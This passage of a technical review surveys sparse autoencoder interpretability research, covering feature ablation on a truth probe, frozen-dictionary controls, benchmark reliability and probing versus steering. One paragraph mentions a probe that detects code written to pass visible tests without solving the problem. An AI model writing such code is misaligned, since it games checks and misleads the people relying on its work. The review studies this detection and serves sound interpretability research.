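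### Two rankings of 16,384 features

The dictionary has 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked them in two ways:

alignment of feature i = |w·d_i|

sensitivity to feature i = average of |∂M/∂f_i|

In these formulas, w is the probe direction t_G, d_i is the feature's direction, and f_i is its activity. M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Alignment measures how much the probe's score changes when the feature becomes one unit more active, and sensitivity measures how much M changes for the same increase.

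The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11 and 14 percent for lists of 16 to 200 features, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

For the main comparison, Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of 16 features. The "shared" set contains features near the top of both lists, though finding 16 of them required going more than 100 places down each list. They also selected an activation-aware set. To do this, they trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature so that the weighted contributions f_i(w·d_i) reproduced the probe's score, and they penalized the total weight. This selection accounts for how active each feature is but uses no information about the model's answers. Only three of its 16 features were also in the top 16 by alignment.

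An answer flips if M changes sign. The probe shift in the table is the relative change in the probe's score.

| What the edit removes | Answers flipped (%) | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1 | – |
| 16 activation-aware features | 17.6 | 0.399 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1 | 0.049 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.164 |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.055 |
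| 16 random features | 0.8 | 0.002 |

After every feature ablation, all the model's outputs were still "True" or "False". This rules out gibberish as the cause of the flips, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass this check. The sizes of the edits are better evidence that they were moderate. Removing the shared set took away only 5.7 percent of the activation's length, compared with 13.9 percent for the probe-aligned set, yet it flipped more answers.

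Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, and the sets kept the same order of effect. Ablating 28 shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for 28 features that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1.0 percent for 28 random features. The gap between the first two sets was smaller than in the main experiment.

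### Why alignment predicts the effect poorly

The probe-aligned features shift the probe's score more than three times as much as the shared features but flip half as many answers. The activation-aware features shift the score the most and also flip the most answers, so features with a large effect on the probe can also have a large effect on the model's answers.

The pattern arises because the rankings omit information that determines an ablation's effect. Let g be the gradient of M with respect to the activation. Ablating feature i changes the probe's score by −f_i(w·d_i) and changes M, to a first approximation, by −f_i(g·d_i). Neither ranking includes f_i, so a feature that is almost always inactive can still rank high. Also, labelled statements determine w, while the model's later layers determine g. An invented example with four features gives the same order of effects as the experiment.

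| Feature | Activity f | w·d | g·d | Change in probe score | Change in M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −8.0 | −2.0 |

A is the most aligned feature and C has the highest sensitivity. B is the only feature in the top two for both alignment and sensitivity, and ablating it changes M more than ablating A or C. Ablating D changes both the probe's score and M the most because D is so active, even though it is not in the top two for either measure.

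The rankings also ignore signs, so features in a set can cancel one another's effects. As Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the shared features, the proportion of answers that flipped rose to 31 percent at 96 features, then fell to 10 percent at 126 because the lower-ranked features pushed the answers back.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested a gradient measure that includes the size of the edit. For an ablation, the measure multiplies the feature's activity by the slope of the output, keeps the sign, and sums over the tokens where the feature is active. In GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91 to 97 percent of ablations that had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The probe scores below 50 percent partly because Guo and colleagues count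 a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change for features that are active only at tokens it doesn't read. Still, the gradient measure's success suggests that Tiwari and colleagues' sensitivity ranking did poorly because it leaves out activity and sign, not because it uses gradients.

Guo and colleagues also prove that no score computed only from recorded activations and outputs can determine an ablation's effect in general. In the two-coordinate example where every activation is (z, z), a model that reads the first coordinate and a model that reads the second give identical outputs on all the data, but deleting the first coordinate disables only the model that reads it.

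The features that respond to a concept in the input are often the wrong ones to edit when steering a model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in two Gemma-2 models two scores. The input score measures whether the words that activate a feature match the words it is associated with in the output vocabulary. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes those associated words more likely. Features rarely scored high on both. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones, while both were low in the middle layers, where Tiwari and colleagues worked. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

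### What the dictionary adds

Removing the single direction t_G flips 18.1 percent of answers, so a null-space test alone gives evidence that the model uses it. If true and false statements are equally common among both affirmative and negated statements, the average activations for true and false statements differ by 2t_G. Removing t_G is then the same as mean projection.

The deletion is incomplete, however. Among affirmatives alone, the averages for true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and the edit leaves the part of t_P that is perpendicular to t_G. The model could still use that part, so 18.1 percent may understate how much it relies on truth.

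The dictionary could divide this effect into parts. Tiwari and colleagues note that the 16 shared features recover two thirds of it and conclude that these features localise the direction's causal effect. But they chose the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, so a large effect on the output is to be expected. Testing on held-out statements guards against chance patterns in the selection data but not against this circularity. The activation-aware set avoids the circularity and flips almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

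The probe shifts raise a more serious doubt about whether the shared features act mainly through t_G. Deleting t_G removes the probe's entire signal and flips 18.1 percent of answers. The shared features flip 12.1 percent but change the probe's score by only about 5 percent, and a change that small should flip few answers if they acted mainly through t_G. Their directions also have components perpendicular to t_G, which probably account for much of the effect, unless large shifts in opposite directions on different statements cancel out in the average.

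A further edit could settle this. If h′ is the activation after ablation and u is t_G scaled to length one, the experimenter can restore the probe's score with

h″ = h′ + ((h − h′)·u)u

and leave the rest of the ablation in place. If the answers still flip, the shared features are working through something other than the truth direction.

The random control is also weak. Most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so the 0.8 percent for random features may largely reflect edits that barely changed the activation. A fairer comparison would use sixteen randomly chosen *active* features, matched for edit size.

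The dictionary also misses part of the activation. The SAE's reconstructions have a normalised squared error of 0.21, where 0 would be perfect. The ablations leave this error in place, so any information about truth that it contains survives. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe that detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem, and found that 74 percent of that probe's signal was in the reconstruction error. Ablating features flipped about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the originals. For the truth probe, the large shift from the activation-aware features shows that the dictionary captures a substantial part of the signal.

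In SHIFT, a person examined each feature and judged what it stood for. This experiment lacks that advantage, and Tiwari and colleagues do not say what kinds of text activate their 16 shared features. Their results so far show where an edit can change the answers, but not which concepts are involved. The experiment also has no untrained dictionary for comparison.

### Nearly all flips go from True to False

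In a run on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues regard this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the ablation. If every answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would have gone from "True" to "False", only slightly fewer than the 86 observed.

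The ablation also made the model less truthful. Its accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, a net loss of 58 correct answers. Since 90 answers flipped, 74 must have gone from correct to wrong and 16 from wrong to correct. Most of the flips were therefore on true statements that the model had called true despite its instructions.

The shared features may carry information about truth that had kept the model honest on these statements, but a general push towards "False" could have the same result. If half the statements were true, the accuracy figures imply that the model had answered "True" to 316 of 400 true statements and 394 of 400 false ones. Its answers to true statements were more divided, so they were probably easier to change. Ablating the same features under the honest prompt, or swapping the meanings of the two answer words, could separate the two explanations. A push towards "False"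 would favour that word whatever it meant, whereas a loss of information about truth should affect both versions of the task.

The effect also varied by topic. In a balanced sample, the ablation flipped 24.3 percent of answers about Spanish–English translations but none about affirmative animal classifications or negated statements about inventors. Such variation is common for SAE features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that a feature's effects on the output rarely had a consistent direction. The effects were especially scattered for features involved in copying or applying a rule from the prompt, as expected if the correct output depends on what the model has to copy.

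These results for the truth probe come from one model, one layer and one kind of prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer and the type of task, and that instructions to judge correctness also change them. The choice of probe matters too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of truth directions in three models, from the difference between class averages to a direction that also adjusts for variation within each class. The best direction for detecting truth was never the best for steering, and the directions that steered better were closer to the difference between averages. Since t_G is close to such a difference, it may influence the answers more than other accurate truth probes.

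### Features that respond to the wording of reasoning

A feature can also predict a behaviour because it responds to words that often accompany that behaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or phrases into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activity of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

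For 248 of the remaining features, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what each one responded to and write counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. The procedure classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of explanations.

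Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty contributes to this. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 1 for a recurring cue word and 100 coordinates of 0.1 each for the varied content of the reasoning. The two parts have the same squared length. With a penalty of λ = 0.4 and a dictionary that has one direction per coordinate, the best sparse code lowers every value by 0.2 and sets values below 0.2 to zero. The cue coordinate becomes 0.8, and all 100 reasoning coordinates become zero.

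This research tests what the features represent and gives little evidence about whether the model uses them. A feature that responds to "wait" could still matter if the word prompts the model to recheck its work. In their only test of behaviour, which was small, Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B. None raised the model's score on competition mathematics above its original 26.7 percent, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent. They did not amplify random features for comparison, so these drops may reflect general damage to the model. They also stress that reasoning may be spread over many features, which tests of individual features would miss.

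Linear probes can make the same mistake. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). The questions for each type came from a different benchmark. The probe was 100 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, about chance, after they used regression to remove the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length.

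Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only format, but the regression could hardly have given another result. Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the average difference between benchmarks also removes the average difference between reasoning types. The theorem from *LEACE* implies that no linear probe can then beat a constant guess on the data used for the fit, however well the model represents reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine information. Their data cannot separate reasoning type from format. The truth datasets make it easier to separate truth from format, because each contains true and false statements with the same wording.

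Sahoo and colleagues also steered the model along the differences between the average activations for each type. This corrected 40.0 percent of previously wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for random directions, and 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. But the test used at most 15 questions, too few to show that steering along the differences has no effect.

### Predicting wrong answers without correcting them

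In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied two Gemma 3 models on multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. Probes on SAE features at the last prompt token distinguished wrong from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. To screen for misleading cues, they excluded features whose activity depended too strongly on the option letters, the prompt template, the order of the answers or the text itself. After further selection, 55 features remained for the main interventions on the answers.

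They edited one feature at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average or increasing it. Editing the selected features in the text of the question or the options corrected 0.189 percent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for random features that were active on the test questions. The margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one changed by an average of 0.187 for the selected features and 0.146 for the random ones. At the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect, 0.237 compared with 0.154. These small or reversed differences show that active random features are a much stricter control than features that may mostly be inactive.

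Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a published method for detecting false outputs. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.775, but random features reached 0.761. In the intervention test, HalluSAE's features changed the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than the other features did, but they did not correct detectably more answers.

A reported 95.5 percent of HalluSAE's features failed the screen for misleading cues. That figure needs a baseline, because the screen rejects any feature that ranks in the top fifth on at least one of four scores. If the scores were independent, it would reject 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, of features in any given setting, whether or not they responded to anything misleading.

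The rarity of corrected answers is consistent with the larger effects on the truth task. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited single features and counted changes from wrong to correct. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features together and counted any change between two possible answers, and most of these changes made correct answers wrong.

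## Untrained dictionaries as a control

An edit to SAE features can change a model's output as predicted without showing that training the dictionary uncovered the variables the model computes with. A dictionary has tens of thousands of directions, and an experimenter who can choose among them might succeed with directions the model does not use. Karvonen and colleagues saw a sign of this when a randomly initialised SAE scored fairly well on one of their automated versions of SHIFT. The natural control is to repeat an experiment with a dictionary that could not have learned its directions from the model.

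### Freezing half of a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set either an SAE's encoder or its decoder to random values, restricted how far those values could change, and trained everything else as usual. They built three variants:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
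- The soft-frozen decoder also starts from random directions but may adjust them. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8 is moved back to that limit.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder vectors, so chance largely decides which texts activate a feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The main experiments used dictionaries of 73,728 features, trained on 500 million tokens, to reconstruct activations with 2,304 entries from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that keeps the largest feature activities across a batch of tokens. Explained variance measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations, and a perfect match scores 1. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use only one or five features.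 Guessing would score 0.5.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the result as 0.69 for the controls against 0.72 for the trained dictionaries on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single variant matches the trained dictionary on both tests. Across two types of SAE and three model layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

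These results still undermine a common inference, because a researcher who saw only the probing score of 0.69 would probably have taken it as a sign that the dictionary had learned meaningful directions, when its directions were random.

### How a random direction can match a concept

In one-feature probing, the experimenter picks the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on that feature alone. Korznikov and colleagues argue that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

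A rough calculation shows that a direction can help predict a concept even when it is almost at right angles to the concept's own direction. Suppose the concept shifts the average activation by ten standard deviations, and that activations within each class are normally distributed with the same spread in all directions. A probe along the concept's direction is then almost perfect. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 with the concept's direction, so it separates the two class averages by only 0.2 standard deviations and reaches 54 percent accuracy. But the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, so it separates the averages by 0.9 standard deviations and reaches 67 percent. It also predicts the concept on new texts.

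The calculation applies most directly to the frozen encoder, because the classifier's only input is the features' activity, which training still shapes when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder's 0.638 is therefore the fairer figure for chance matches. It is significantly below the trained dictionary's 0.721 but well above guessing.

A defender of SAEs could object that they represent a concept with a group of features, so testing one at a time is unfair. The results give this objection some support, since the trained dictionary's lead over the best frozen variant grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, although frozen dictionaries still do well.

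### Changing a city's country

The editing scores come from RAVEL, which tests whether an experimenter can change one fact in a model without disturbing related ones. For example, the unedited model outputs that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. To change the country, the experimenter encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, replaces the values of selected Paris features with Tokyo's, and decodes the result back into the model. The edit succeeds if the model then outputs that Paris is in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of the success rate for changing the target fact and the rate for leaving other facts unchanged.

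An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it changes no country but preserves everything else. One of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries for Llama-3-8B scored 0.485 on editing, even though it explained none of the variance and its features predicted concepts no better than guessing. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table achieves about a quarter of the trained dictionary's gain, and the frozen encoder achieves about two thirds. At the other two layers in the study, even trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the close match between trained and frozen dictionaries there is uninformative.

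The soft-frozen decoder does match the trained one at layer 12, but it is less random than its name suggests. If r is a feature's starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder may learn

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

In so many dimensions, almost any concept's direction is nearly at right angles to r. Training can therefore give d a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, far above the 0.09 available by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that a given direction lies within the permitted distance of at least one starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary concept, but d could still match the concept closely enough to be useful.

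The tests with tighter limits are more persuasive. When every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting value, the best possible match to a typical concept was about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681. Small adjustments to random directions are apparently enough to produce most of the effect.

RAVEL also lets the experimenter combine many features. A trained mask selects them by switching each feature's transfer on or off. When Hoang and colleagues ran the test on cities and countries in Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the mask selected 12,900 features in a ReLU SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE and 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Combining thousands of directions can produce many different edits even if none of them represents "country". A high score is therefore evidence that the dictionary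 can produce the right edit, but not that it contains a feature for the fact.

Researchers doubted SAEs on this test well before the frozen controls. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger applied it to four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, trying to change which country the model assigned to a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. The SAE features struggled to match the model's own neurons, and none of the four SAEs came close to directions trained with DAS.

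### How reliable are the scores?

Small gaps between trained and frozen dictionaries matter only if the tests can measure them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. He ran each test five times on one fixed SAE to measure noise. He also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features to check whether SAEs with higher scores matched the features' true directions more closely.

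The table gives the score on the fixed SAE, the smallest difference that two single runs can reliably detect, and the rank correlation with the match to the true directions. SCR and TPP are the automated versions of SHIFT.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | – |
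| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 | – |
| RAVEL, changing the target fact | 0.676 | 0.075 | – |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 features ablated | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Probing is the most trustworthy of these, especially with 113 datasets, but the 0.03 difference between the trained dictionary and the frozen decoder is no larger than the random variation expected from a single pair of runs on five datasets.

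RAVEL's overall score is very repeatable for a fixed SAE, but Chanin could not check it against true features because the test requires a real language model. Repeatability on one SAE is also weak evidence that a retrained SAE would score the same. In Korznikov and colleagues' runs, the trained dictionary's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across seeds, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is too small to distinguish from seed variation.

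SCR and TPP did worst. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. With the usual 10 features, TPP had no correlation with the true match (−0.03), and a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP also correlated with true quality on features so rare that the dictionaries were not expected to learn them. A sound test should show no correlation there. Chanin recommends against using either test to compare SAEs.

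This weakens the case for choosing between dictionaries by their SCR or TPP scores. It does not invalidate the original SHIFT result, which directly measured a classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a dictionary isolates the concepts a model represents, its features should make practical tasks easier. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large studies that tested this, both with disappointing results for SAEs.

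Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations and others on SAE features computed from those activations. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they expected SAE features to help where it is hard to learn a good classifier from activations. The SAE classifiers did not outperform the activation classifiers, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

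A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that testing a single layer favours ordinary probes. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues from the tested layer, which a probe limited to a few SAE features cannot do. A respondent agreed in principle but doubted that it would make much difference.

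AxBench (2025) covered 500 concepts and also tested steering. The model had to write a fluent, relevant answer to a question, such as "where should I visit today?", that included a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model judged the answers. Prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAE steering. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, beat the SAE at detecting concepts.

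These studies are better evidence about SAEs as tools than about whether a model uses SAE features. An ordinary probe can outperform SAEs at detection by finding a direction the model ignores, like the (1, 0) probe in the two-coordinate example. It also has an advantage because, as Peng and colleagues point out, features computed from an activation cannot contain more information than the activation itself. Prompting outperforms SAEs at steering because training has made models good at following instructions.

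Other edits to the activations offer a closer comparison. Chanin notes that AxBench found steering with SAEs less effective than steering with the difference between class averages, the same kind of direction that mean projection deletes. But AxBench steered with the feature that best predicted the concept in the input, and Arad and colleagues later found that such features are often poor choices for changing the output. The choice of feature, rather than the dictionary, may therefore explain part of the SAEs' poor result.

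### Does the model need single features?

Ablating individual features tests their role more directly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest case, features tied to one word and its variants. They selected features whose directions closely matched a word's vector, ablated each one wherever it was active, and measured the change in the model's score for that word. As controls, they ablated similarly active features from the same SAE. They tested all 208 layers covered by seven sets of dictionaries for five models. In 178 of those layers, the word's score fell significantly more than it did under the control ablations.

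The way the features were selected explains part of this effect. A direction that resembles a word's vector is likely to raise that word's score at the output, so subtracting it should lower the score. Cho and colleagues checked this with controls matched for similarity to word vectors, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. But the features are active where their word has just occurred, so the experiment mostly measures the score for repeating that word, which is rarely the right continuation.

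The effects were also small for most words. Ablation lowered the score by an average of 0.52 for numbers and 0.22 for function words, but by only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which made up about half the features. Just 13 percent of noun features changed the score by more than 0.1.

Whether SAE features are necessary depends on the dictionary. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Google's GemmaScope dictionaries and in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK dictionaries. Features from a third family, LlamaScope, seemed especially dispensable. For 96 to 98 percent of them, the word's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value after ablation. But Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on two 8B models and the other dictionaries only on smaller or different ones, so this contrast mixes the effect of the dictionary with that of the model.

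Ablating several features together has larger effects. Hoang and colleagues looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90 percent of the prompts for a task, regardless of the prompts' wording, and found sets of 4 to 78 features. They ablated each set at the last token of the prompt, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the result with ablating 20 sets of other features that had similar activity. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct, first for the chosen features and then for the matched controls.

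| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 95.7 / 98.3 | 65.1 / 95.7 | 64.3 / 95.8 |
| Give the label for a set of words | 76.5 / 93.4 | 18.4 / 93.6 | 19.9 / 94.7 |
| Apply a rule about invented words | 71.3 / 94.4 | 47.1 / 95.7 | 17.9 / 92.1 |
| Translate a word | 89.9 / 98.7 | 72.9 / 98.2 | 66.0 / 97.5 |

This is stronger evidence than most of the ablations in the truth-probe experiment. The selection did not use the output's sensitivity to the features, so it did not guarantee a large effect, and the controls were active features instead of mostly silent ones. The effect again depended heavily on the dictionary. Removing nine TopK features left the model almost unable to give the right label, while removing 25 ReLU features left three quarters of its answers correct. Since the model was the same, these figures cannot both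 measure how much it depends on one set of underlying variables. Hoang and colleagues did not run the test with frozen dictionaries, which would show whether such large effects require learned directions.

### When the true features are known

With synthetic activations, researchers can check directly whether a dictionary finds the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations by summing about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE and counted a true direction as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

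When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the rest recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. TopK did not have this advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen variants again came close to the trained version.

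Another weakness appears when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why superposition makes such combinations hard for a linear probe. In a two-dimensional example, three concepts have directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and each active concept has a strength between 0 and 1. The training data contains A with B, and B with C, but never A with C.

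A probe can detect whether A is stronger than 0.5 by computing x + 0.58y from the activation (x, y). This value equals the strength of A when A occurs with B, and it is never positive when B occurs with C, so the probe makes no errors on the training data. When A and C occur together at full strength, the activation is (0.5, −0.87) and the value is 0, so the probe classifies A as absent.

Sparse coding solves this case by computing the feature values separately for each activation. Given the dictionary directions, it searches for the values that minimise essentially the same loss as SAE training, which is reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity.

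The only combination of at most two concepts with positive strengths that gives (0.5, −0.87) is A and C, so the search can find the right answer even if that pair has not appeared before. An SAE replaces the search with a fixed encoder, which learns from the combinations in its training data.

The number of dimensions also favours this kind of search. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, theory suggests that about 920 dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations with a few thousand dimensions, which is between these two figures.

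In synthetic tests with up to 10,000 concepts, sparse coding with the true dictionary classified new combinations with about 97 percent accuracy. With a learned dictionary, its accuracy was 92 percent for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the probe at any number of concepts.

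Barin-Pacela and colleagues first blamed the SAE's encoder. The abstract they published in August 2026 reports that a separate search for each input substantially improves results on new combinations, even with a dictionary learned by an SAE. In an updated text, they conclude instead that many of the learned directions are wrong and that a better search cannot make up for this. The updated conclusion fits Korznikov and colleagues' results, but it is a more serious problem for feature ablation, because the experimenter would be subtracting the wrong directions.

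On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight classification tasks, compared with 95.6 percent for ordinary probes and 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE. None of these tasks held out combinations of concepts for testing, because no public benchmark does. The advantage on new combinations has therefore been shown only on synthetic data.

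### Finding concepts nobody thought to test

After results like those of Kantamneni and colleagues and AxBench, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues argue that such results apply only to tasks like probing and steering, where the experimenter names the concept in advance and has many good ways to act on it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the experimenter does not know which concept matters and needs a list of candidates.

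In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe each one. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the representations without an SAE.

In another example, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions.

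Comparisons with simpler methods do not undermine the use of SAEs to discover concepts, because a linear probe cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. Unreliable features also do less harm in this use, because researchers can check the results without the SAE. For example, if an SAE suggests that headlines about protests attract more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines independently and test the claim. This check can expose a false suggestion, but it cannot reveal a concept that the dictionary missed.

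Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The predictions were 88 percent accurate for the soft-frozen decoder and 90 percent for the trained one, so a nearly random dictionary can also supply plausible concepts. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 70 percent. The headline study did not compare its SAE with a frozen dictionary, so it is unclear how much of the SAE's success came from learning the right directions.

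Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen variants alongside any new SAE and measuring the gap between them on each test separately. To apply the same control to a claim about what a model uses, researchers would repeat the ablation with features from a frozen dictionary, choosing them by the same rule and matching the size of the edit.

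## Directions that detect a behaviour but do not control it

Editing a model's activations along a direction often doesn't change its behaviour, even when a probe can decode information from that direction almost perfectly. This may be because the model doesn't use the information. But the edit may also be of the wrong kind or in the wrong place, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

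### A signal that is readable from the start of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and control over the course of training. Xun used six of EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) between step 1,000 and step 143,000. The tasks contrasted answer formats, either plain or with added difficulties such as distracting cues or a learned preference for another answer.

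Xun made three measurements:

- **Internal readability** is the AUROC of a logistic regression probe trained on the residual stream to predict the target label.
- **Behavioural readability** is the AUROC of the model's own answer score s, which is the score of the designated answer token minus the highest score of any other token.
- **Causal efficacy** is the effect on s of adding the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activation.

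As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length at the same place. If e is the average change in s from the probe's direction, and the changes from random directions have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

z = (e − μ)/σ

For example, if random pushes change s by 0.001 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the probe's direction changes it by 0.007, z is 1.5. Xun treats values between −2 and 2 as no effect.

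The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. Behavioural readability, which is based on the models' own answers, rose much later. In the 12B model, it was 0.524 at step 1,000, close to chance, and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. The table gives the lowest, highest and final values of z for each model.

| Model | Lowest z | Highest z | z at the last checkpoint |
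|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.95 (step 8,000) | 0.55 (step 32,000) | −0.60 |
| 410M | −2.65 (step 2,000) | 1.22 (step 143,000) | 1.22 |
| 1B | −1.81 (step 1,000) | 1.38 (step 16,000) | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | −2.68 (step 1,000) | 0.75 (step 16,000) | −0.56 |
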